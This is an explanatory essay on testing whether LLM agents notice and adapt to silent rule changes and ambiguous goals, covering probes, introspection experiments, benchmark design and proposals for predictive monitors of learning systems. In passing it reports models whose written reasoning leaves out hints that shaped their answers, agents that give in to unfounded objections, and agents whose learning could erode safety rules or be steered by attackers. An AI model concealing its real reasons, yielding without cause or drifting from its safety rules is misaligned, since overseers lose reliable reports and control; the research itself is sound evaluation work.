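Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared probes with models' reports and actions. Three open models played games in which something was hidden, such as another player's card or an opponent's strategy. In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate about the hidden facts than the models' own statements. In about 95% of games, a player who acted optimally on the beliefs decoded by the probe would have earned more than the model did. A similar probe given only the raw information in the prompt stayed near chance at identifying the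 opponent's type, which suggests that the network, not the probe, had computed the type.

To apply this method to a rule change, researchers could train a probe on runs where they know when the rule changed, then check whether the signal appears before the agent switches. They would need to include odd but harmless events, or the probe might only learn to detect surprise. They would also have to alter the signal to see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Sobotka and colleagues tried this in their games and found that pushing the network's activity towards a particular belief changed its actions only weakly.

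### Can a model report its own state?

A model can infer from wrong totals that prices have changed, as a person would, without inspecting its own network. Self-inspection matters when a researcher wants to know whether a report such as "I am no longer sure about this column" reflects anything in the network or is just plausible text.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this by putting a known state into the network. He recorded the pattern of activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the activity of Claude Opus 4.1. He told the model that someone might inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one. With the best settings, the model detected the injection and correctly identified the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. To count as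 a success, the model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own answer. Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable.

The model might have detected only that something was odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but they didn't alter its internal activity. They couldn't run the test on Lindsey's model, so they used open models. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced his basic result, but they also reported many of these manipulated prompts as injected thoughts. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injected thoughts.

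*Latent Introspection* (2026) replies that a strange prompt also changes a network's internal activity, so the models may have noticed the change and been confused only about its source. In its test, researchers injected a concept during one turn and removed the injection before asking about it in the next. The visible text was identical with and without the injection, yet the answers carried some information about which concept had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could often detect an injection without being able to identify the concept, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

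Detecting that something is odd would still be useful to an agent at work. Like a failed predictive check, it gives the agent a reason to investigate but doesn't identify the fault. If the agent then makes a plausible guess at the cause, it could tell the manager that the price column has changed when the real fault is in the list of customers.

Training can make these reports much more accurate. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), extra training let a model detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false alarms. Singh and colleagues caution that such training may give a model a mechanism specific to the task and reveal little about its general abilities. An agent could likewise learn to announce rule changes in a benchmark without getting better at doubting its beliefs elsewhere.

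### When the question creates the doubt

The simplest way to find out whether an agent has noticed a change is to ask it, but the question itself suggests that something has changed. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1, without explaining the experiment, whether it was experiencing anything unusual. It said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one, a d-prime of only about 0.6. Just two of the 50 answers with an injection hinted at real awareness of it.

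A prompt can also produce the checking it was meant to measure. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how well models corrected the same errors in their own output and in text from someone else. They often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct elsewhere, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%, and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. The models were clearly able to find these errors, but a researcher who added "Wait" would learn almost nothing about how often they do so unprompted.

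The order of the questions also matters. Gemma 4 31B's success at labelling defeating facts fell from 97.0% to 26.4% when Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of a new fact before asking whether the conclusion still held. The model's apparent understanding of the evidence had depended partly on answering the question about the conclusion first.

Asking a model to look for faults may simply lower its confidence in everything. In the programming study, the instruction to look for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 11 points for fixes that worked and 12 points for fixes that didn't. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30, but it got no better at spotting bad fixes. Kaddour and colleagues reduced the error to 0.01 just by rescaling the original estimates. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 8 points for good fixes and 16 for bad ones, which would be a real improvement if it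 held up in a larger sample.

Repeated questions can also interfere with the work. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, average task success fell from 28.6% to 27.0% as agents received more elaborate instructions for tracking their uncertainty. An experimenter can avoid this by copying the session and asking only in the copy. Asking the same question in copies of sessions where nothing has changed would show how much doubt the question itself causes.

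### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Written reasoning avoids some of these problems because the agent produces it without being asked about a change. ARC Prize used it to find false theories that a score would have hidden. But a written explanation may leave out what caused the action.

Researchers have tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting hints in the prompt. If the answer follows the hint, the hint probably influenced it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models used such hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. The database agent might similarly copy last week's successful query and then write a sensible explanation about currencies. To check, an experimenter could remove the evidence that the explanation mentions and run the same step again. If the agent does the same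 thing, that evidence probably wasn't the reason for its action.

Making an agent work from its stated beliefs can tie them more closely to its actions. In *EvoBelief* (2026), an agent writes down beliefs about its environment, tests them and stores the verified ones in a record that it uses in later tasks. The language model might still ignore an entry, but an experimenter can check for this by editing the entry and seeing whether the agent's actions change accordingly.

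### Giving in without noticing

An agent may also agree that it was wrong just because somebody said so. If the manager writes "That can't be right", the agent may apologise and produce a different list without having found any fault in the first. *BeliefShift* (2026) distinguishes revision, where external evidence changes a model's belief, from drift, where the model's own bias changes the belief without any new information.

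To test whether an agent recognises its errors or just gives in, the manager should object to correct answers as well as wrong ones. If the agent withdraws 80% of its wrong answers but also 75% of its right ones, its d-prime is only about 0.2, and it is mostly giving in. The objection should contain no new facts in either case, because the agent could reasonably change its mind in response to them.

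This test works less well for goals. If the manager says "That isn't what I meant by best", her objection is strong evidence that the agent misunderstood, because she knows what she meant. The agent should accept the correction whether or not it already had doubts, so an experimenter would have to look for signs of doubt from before she spoke, such as a question about the ranking or an alternative list.

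### Does recognition matter apart from behaviour?

A manager might reasonably say that she wants correct totals and doesn't care whether an agent recognises its errors. If two agents would do the same thing in every situation, it makes no practical difference to her whether one of them also registers its errors. On this view, researchers should measure behaviour after a change and leave the question of recognition to philosophers.

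No test covers every situation. Suppose two agents stop dividing Electronics prices by 100. One has concluded that these prices switched from cents to dollars in June. The other has copied a query that recently earned a good score. They do equally well on every question about current prices. Then the manager asks for a comparison with an archived report from May, which lists prices in cents. The first agent has what it needs to convert the old figures, while the second will probably compare cents with dollars. Measuring recognition could have let us predict this difference before the manager asked.

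Someone who cares only about behaviour can rightly answer that the experimenter should have included the question about May, but nobody can list every such question in advance, especially for an agent that will work for months in a changing office. The disagreement is therefore partly about evidence. Recognition is worth measuring if reports or probes are better than past behaviour alone at predicting how agents will cope with new cases; otherwise, the manager is right to ignore them.

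The calculation that Li, Ma and Wang used for hidden states could settle whether a measure of recognition adds anything to what past behaviour predicts. The outside evidence would be everything an agent did up to some point after a rule change, and the outcome would be its success on kinds of questions it hadn't yet met. Their gains of 0.004 and 0.039 give the sceptic some support, but they come from a small model answering separate questions in a setting that didn't change. When the rules change, past behaviour may predict success less well, so a measure of recognition could add more.

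## How should a test of continuing adaptation be built?

Most of the tests described so far vary one difficulty at a time. AdaExploreBench changes the rules but gives the agent a clear goal, while AM-Bench leaves the goal unclear but keeps the rules fixed. The database agent may meet both difficulties in the same week. To find out whether they are worse together than apart, experimenters need a test that varies both.

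### Crossing the two difficulties

A crossed design has four conditions, because the manager's request is either clear or ambiguous and the rules either stay fixed or change without notice. The tasks, model and harness are the same in all four. The success rates below are hypothetical.

| | Rules fixed | Rules silently changed |
|---|---|---|
| Goal stated | 90% | 70% |
| Goal ambiguous | 75% | 35% |

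Ambiguity alone costs the agent 15 points, and a silent change alone costs it 20. If the two effects were separate, an agent facing both would lose 35 points and score 55%. It scores 35%, so the other 20 points belong to the combination. Statisticians call this an interaction:

$$I = (35 - 70) - (75 - 90) = -20.$$

The two difficulties may interact, because a report can be rejected for a misread goal or a broken query, so each difficulty obscures the evidence about the other.

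Good results under easy conditions may not carry over to hard ones. In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded more often than three other models when the instructions were complete, but came fourth and fifth on average when the instructions were incomplete.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. Ambiguity divides the agent's odds of success by 3, from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, and the rule change divides them by about 3.9. Together, these two effects would give odds of 0.78 to 1, or a success rate of 44%, so on this scale the interaction accounts for only 9 percentage points. Percentage points suit a manager who cares how many reports fail, but experimenters should choose the scale before they see the results. They also need tasks of moderate difficulty, because a score that has reached zero can't fall further.

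A badly chosen rule change can produce a misleading interaction. Suppose the Electronics prices switch from cents to dollars. An agent that takes "best customers" to mean the biggest spenders will see strange totals, but one that ranks customers by number of orders will never use the price column. On average, the agents with an ambiguous goal would then see less evidence of the change. Renaming the orders table avoids the problem because both rankings use that table.

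Experimenters should also report how large each change was. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) defines one total for changes in reward, $B_r$, and another for changes in the environment rules, $B_p$. Each total adds up the largest change between one episode and the next. They combine as

$$V = B_r + H\,B_p,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. The change in rules gets the extra factor because it can affect every later step.

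### Existing tests that come close

A search of preprints in late 2026 found no benchmark that combines ambiguous goals with unannounced rule changes, though one may exist elsewhere. Several published tests contain some of the parts such a benchmark would need.

The closest existing test is the grid game in Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026). The agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door. It also has two unstated goals, to take few steps and to earn a high score. Some tiles follow hidden rules, and conditions shift every 25 steps. However, the unstated goals are present in every game, so the experiment can't measure how much they reduce performance. A notice in the agent's event log also announces each shift.

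Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that some models partly inferred the unstated goals. On the smallest grid, GPT-5 mini took 23 steps on average and GPT-5.2 took 35, but these averages cover only the games each model won. GPT-5 mini won 34% of its games and GPT-5.2 won 48%, so GPT-5 mini's average may be lower only because the games it won were shorter.

*Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2025) has a navigation task with nearly the right structure. One version moves the goal, another moves the puddles that the agent must avoid, and a third moves both. But the goal isn't ambiguous in the way the manager's request is, because the reward depends on the agent's distance from the goal, which gives the agent a numerical clue to the goal's location at every step.

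*GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) tests changed layouts and reversed rewards in separate experiments. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses changing goals, with users whose hidden preferences can change at any time. The games in ARC-AGI-3 hide both the rules and the goal, but they weren't designed to make earlier rules stop holding. *Twin* (2026) points out that an agent in those games can check its account of the rules after every action, but must explore to find out whether it has the right goal. An agent may therefore learn much more about the rules than about the goal from the same amount of experience.

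The crossed test could extend Continual Learning Bench (Asawa et al.), in which each task can have variants that change the environment, in an order set by a schedule. Adding a clear and an ambiguous version of each request would complete the test.

### Controls

The four success rates would show how much an agent lost, but not why. Each control below can rule out one explanation for a poor score.

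| Control | What the experimenter does | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Continues a copy of the session under the old rules | The later tasks were harder, or the session was too long |
| Announced change | Tells the agent that the rules have just changed, but not how | The agent can't learn the new rule |
| Experience erased | Clears the agent's notes and history when the rules change | Outdated experience misled the agent |
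| True goal revealed | States the intended goal when the rules change | The agent was still unsure of the goal |
| Human participants | Gives people the same task and information | Nobody could have worked out the answer |

If announcing the change restores the agent's score, the agent can learn the new rule and its main problem was noticing the change. *BlindToChange* (2026) gives a reason to expect this pattern, since it reports that agents with web search could find changes when asked about them but often failed to look when the request didn't mention any.

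Telling an agent its goal at the moment of the change is different from telling it at the start. In the illustration, an agent that knows the goal throughout scores 70% after a silent change. If an agent that learns the goal only when the change happens scores 50%, the 20-point gap reflects what the second agent did, or failed to learn, while its goal was unclear.

Human participants need the same instructions, the same chance to take notes and the same number of attempts as the agents. An unannounced change may surprise a person only once, since anyone who has met one will look for the next. Experimenters should therefore mix in sessions where nothing changes, both for people and for agents that keep their memory between sessions.

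Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, show how to run the experience-erased control on a large scale, although they erase experience after every task, not just at a change. Their benchmark, ReScopeBench, contains 352 tasks with stated goals in 18 simulated applications, and 26 silent changes. Each of 20 models worked through every series of tasks twice, once keeping its notes and history and once losing them after each task. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 74.0 out of 100 with its experience and 24.8 without it.

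Sol averaged 39.1 with its experience on the first task that each change affected. Those tasks may have been harder than the rest, so this score doesn't prove that outdated notes misled it. The right comparison is with Sol's score on the same tasks after its experience was cleared. The two runs can also diverge because each agent's actions alter the application it works in. Branching both runs from one saved session, as Ye did with meeting tools, avoids that problem.

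ReScopeBench also checks what agents write down. Suppose a delivery directory moves but the delivery policy stays the same. An agent might find the new directory and finish the task, yet leave the old path in its notes or delete the policy by mistake. Its task score would look the same as that of an agent that updated its notes correctly. After the first affected task, no model had correctly recorded more than 37.6% of the required updates. (A language model, GPT-6 Astra, graded the notes and was also one of the models tested, so its own result needs an independent check.)

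A test needs more than one change per session. Yin and Du tested ways of updating memory in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. Their method, GLOVE, rechecks memories that conflict with new results. A simpler method keeps only the latest result of each action. After one change, both succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts, so a test with a single change would have rated them equal. After another change, GLOVE succeeded in 15 and the simpler method in none. A move that used to lead into a hole had become safe, but the simpler method still had the old result on record and never tried the move again in 381 actions.

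### Scoring a goal with several reasonable readings

AM-Bench scores every version of a task against the complete instructions. This makes the conditions easy to compare, but it penalizes an agent for choosing another sensible reading.

A fairer method starts before the test, by asking a group of people what the request means. Suppose 60% of them take "best customers" to mean the biggest spenders and 40% take it to mean the most loyal. If $w_\theta$ is the share who chose reading $\theta$, and $s(a,\theta)$ is the quality of answer $a$ under that reading, the score for a first answer could be

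$$S(a) = \sum_\theta w_\theta\, s(a,\theta).$$

Suppose a list ranked by spending is worth 1 under the spending reading and 0.2 under the loyalty reading. With the two readings weighted 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.68, and a loyalty list with the values reversed scores 0.52. An alphabetical list that is useless under both readings scores zero. An agent that loses 0.1 for asking a question, then gives the right list, scores 0.9. Asking therefore scores higher than guessing, unless the penalty for a question is too large.

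Later answers should be graded more strictly, because by then the agent has had evidence about the goal. The experimenter could secretly assign each simulated manager one of the two goals, with a 60% chance that it is spending, and have her correct the agent's lists accordingly. After a few corrections, only lists that fit the assigned goal would count as correct. An agent that always guessed "spending" would be right 60% of the time, so one that had learned from the corrections should do better.

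This method doesn't cover a manager who has conflicting goals. In the grid game, nobody specified how many extra steps a higher score was worth, so there is no fair way to rank an agent that saves steps against one that earns points. An experimenter could set how many extra steps each point is worth and reveal this through the user's reactions. *UserToolBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can infer a user's preferences from past behaviour, leaves conflicting goals and reversed preferences to future work.

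### How many episodes are enough?

Suppose one agent detects half of all rule changes and another detects 60%. Experimenters usually accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when none exists (the significance level), and want an 80% chance of finding a real one (the power). The number of episodes needed for each agent is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.5\times0.5+0.6\times0.4)}{(0.6-0.5)^2} \approx 385.$$

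An interaction is harder to measure, because it combines the chance errors of four conditions instead of two.

| What the test should detect | Episodes per condition | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rates of 50% and 60% | 385 | 770 |
| The 20-point interaction in the illustration | 141 | 564 |
| A 10-point interaction (45% with both difficulties) | 577 | 2,308 |

Detecting an interaction half as large takes about four times as many episodes. These figures also assume that episodes are independent, which episodes from the same environment rarely are. If 385 episodes came from 18 environments and results within an environment had a correlation of 0.1, they would provide only as much information as 127 independent episodes. Adding environments therefore helps more than adding runs in the same few. Using the same environments in all four conditions also helps, because differences in difficulty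 then partly cancel out.

Published tests are often much smaller. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka varied one difficulty at a time, using five games per setting. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, its result from five games has a standard error of 22 percentage points, so their finding that moderate noise can help some models may be due to chance.

A small sample can be enough to detect a very large effect. Yin and Du ran ten pairs of FrozenLake sessions, each pair starting from identical memories. After the second change, adding GLOVE to a basic memory system raised the success rate from 0% to 75%, and every pair improved. If GLOVE made no difference, all ten pairs would improve by chance about once in a thousand times. The result is convincing for this game, but it isn't evidence about other environments.

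Cost limits how much experimenters can run. Running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history through one task in Continual Learning Bench cost about $5 on average. At that price, the 564 episodes in the table would cost $2,820 for one system, and the 2,308 episodes $11,540, before adding any controls. A sensible compromise is to run the four main conditions in full and use the controls only where an agent does badly.

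### Training, harnesses and realism

A model may do well on a test because its training included similar tasks. To reduce this risk, *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) uses games with new hidden rules, some of them designed to contradict common game knowledge. Ten of its 20 games repeat exactly, while the other ten change their visible layout but keep the main rule. An agent that improves only when the layout repeats has probably memorised a solution without learning the rule.

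*More Rules, Longer Lists?* (2026) checks for prior knowledge directly, using probes to confirm that a hidden rule can't be recovered without feedback. A crossed test needs the same check for its goals, because a request isn't ambiguous for a model that can guess the intended reading from the wording alone.

A model can also learn to expect a change. ReScopeBench varies the timing, with the first change falling between the fifth and thirteenth tasks. But every series contains at least one change, so a model can safely assume that one will come.

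Using the same harness for every model can favour some of them. In AM-Bench, switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success with incomplete instructions by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. As in the dispute over ARC-AGI-3, testers can report results from a common harness and from each developer's preferred one separately. *SCLATE* makes this easier by running existing harnesses without changes to their source code and recording all their calls to the model.

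More realistic tests are harder to score exactly. A grid world has a known rule and a known best action at every step, but it may not predict how an agent will behave in an office. A real manager may not know exactly what she wanted at a given time. Simulated users fall between the two in realism and ease of scoring. *UserToolBench* acknowledges that its artificial dialogues may not match how people hesitate, change the subject or correct misunderstandings.

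Random failures also make a test more realistic. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) combines them with lasting changes to tools. A fair test must give the agent enough attempts to tell a random failure from a new rule. A practical approach is to measure how random failures and lasting changes interact in an exactly scored environment, then check whether the same agents do well on a smaller, realistic set of tasks.

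### Two earlier research programmes

Researchers faced many of these problems before language-model agents existed. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched its Lifelong Learning Machines program in 2017. The program's evaluations alternated learning periods with tests during which the systems stopped learning. They measured how well a system kept its old skills, whether learning one task helped with later or earlier ones, and how its performance and learning speed compared with those of a system trained on a single task. Case studies found trade-offs between these measures, including the one between keeping old skills (stability) and learning new ones (plasticity), so one overall score could hide an important weakness.

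In 2019 DARPA started SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). Its evaluators introduced something new partway through a series of episodes, in settings including Monopoly and a version of Angry Birds. They measured whether an agent detected the novelty without an earlier false alarm, how long detection took, and how well the agent performed afterwards. In some trials they told the agent when the novelty began, which is the announced-change control. Agents built for the programme detected and adapted to some novelties, but results varied by game and kind of novelty. Neither programme seems to have tested silent changes in combination with an ambiguous goal.

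### Testing a system that keeps changing

Even a well-designed test measures a system only as it is on the day of the test. After six months at work, the database agent may have thousands of notes, some out of date. Two copies of the same agent at different companies will also have learned different things. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators should study a system's behavioural trajectory, meaning how its behaviour changes as it learns.

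They describe a system's behaviour at any point by a profile of its capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). Learning can damage either. An agent might get better at one kind of work and worse at another, or gradually stop following its safety rules. This could happen through ordinary use or because an attacker chose the agent's experiences. For instance, a coding assistant that helps a security researcher could become skilled at attacking software without anyone intending it.

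The first of the proposal's two parts is a sandbox, a controlled environment where many copies of a system learn from different histories. Evaluators can write the inputs, simulate users who react to the system, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals, they pause each copy's learning and measure its profile. This shows which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how likely each is.

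The other part is a predictive monitor, which forecasts how a particular system will behave after further experience. Its training examples come from the sandbox histories, and each one pairs the system's state and next interactions with the profile that evaluators later measured. The monitor should also report how uncertain its forecast is. For the database agent, it might forecast that another month of revising the same notes will probably make the agent's answers less accurate.

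Evaluators can pause the agent's learning to measure its current skills, but a test of adaptation needs learning left on. To run the crossed design at one of these intervals, they would have to copy the agent, let the copy learn during the test and delete it afterwards. Comparing the results of copies made in the first week and the sixth month would show whether experience had made the agent better or worse at coping with change.

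Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that two obstacles may be fundamental. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow until prediction fails, as in weather forecasting. If the difference between two copies of an agent doubled every session, a difference of 0.1% would grow to 100% after about ten sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about three sessions.

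The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. Copies in the sandbox may all settle into a harmless pattern even though a rare history would lead to a harmful one. If 300 randomly chosen histories all end well, evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of such histories end badly. With a million users, that could still mean nearly 10,000 bad outcomes. The 1% limit also doesn't apply to an attacker, who would look for a history that ends badly.

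A single example can prove that either obstacle exists, but no number of good results can rule it out. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to build systems that are easier to predict. Developers could use update rules that make small differences shrink instead of grow, limit how much experience a system accumulates, or pause and reverse its learning when the monitor's forecasts become unreliable.

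Pacchiardi and colleagues answer five alternative views. One is that no general-purpose system can avoid both obstacles. They reply that only experiments can settle this, which is reasonable but leaves open the possibility that the proposal won't work. Another is that nobody can fully test agents before release, because users keep building new ones. They accept that this is a problem and think that studying trajectories would be part of the solution.

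Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that existing output filters are not enough, because a filter may miss a new ability or catch it too late. They acknowledge that safety testers already explore possible behaviours by retraining and attacking models before release, with a similar aim, but point out that current tests ignore what a particular system goes on to experience. This is their best argument for monitors, though it does less to show how the sandboxes differ from existing tests. Retesting the system fully after every step of learning, as researchers can with simpler systems, isn't feasible for a general-purpose system that learns separately from each user.

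Nobody appears to have tried the full proposal yet. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one early example of a monitor, a statistical model built by Eric Bigelow and colleagues in 2025. It predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its context. This covers learning within a session, but not learning through months of saved notes or through changes to the weights.

Anyone who builds a monitor must also test it. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed model for tracking the risk from an AI system, recommends checking its predictions on unseen interactions, then changing one part of the monitored system at a time. If only the training data get worse, the risk rating for data should rise while the others stay roughly steady. Evaluators could test a monitor for the database agent in a similar way by putting outdated table names in the notes of one copy of the agent, leaving another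 copy unchanged, and checking whether the monitor predicted which copy would start giving wrong answers.
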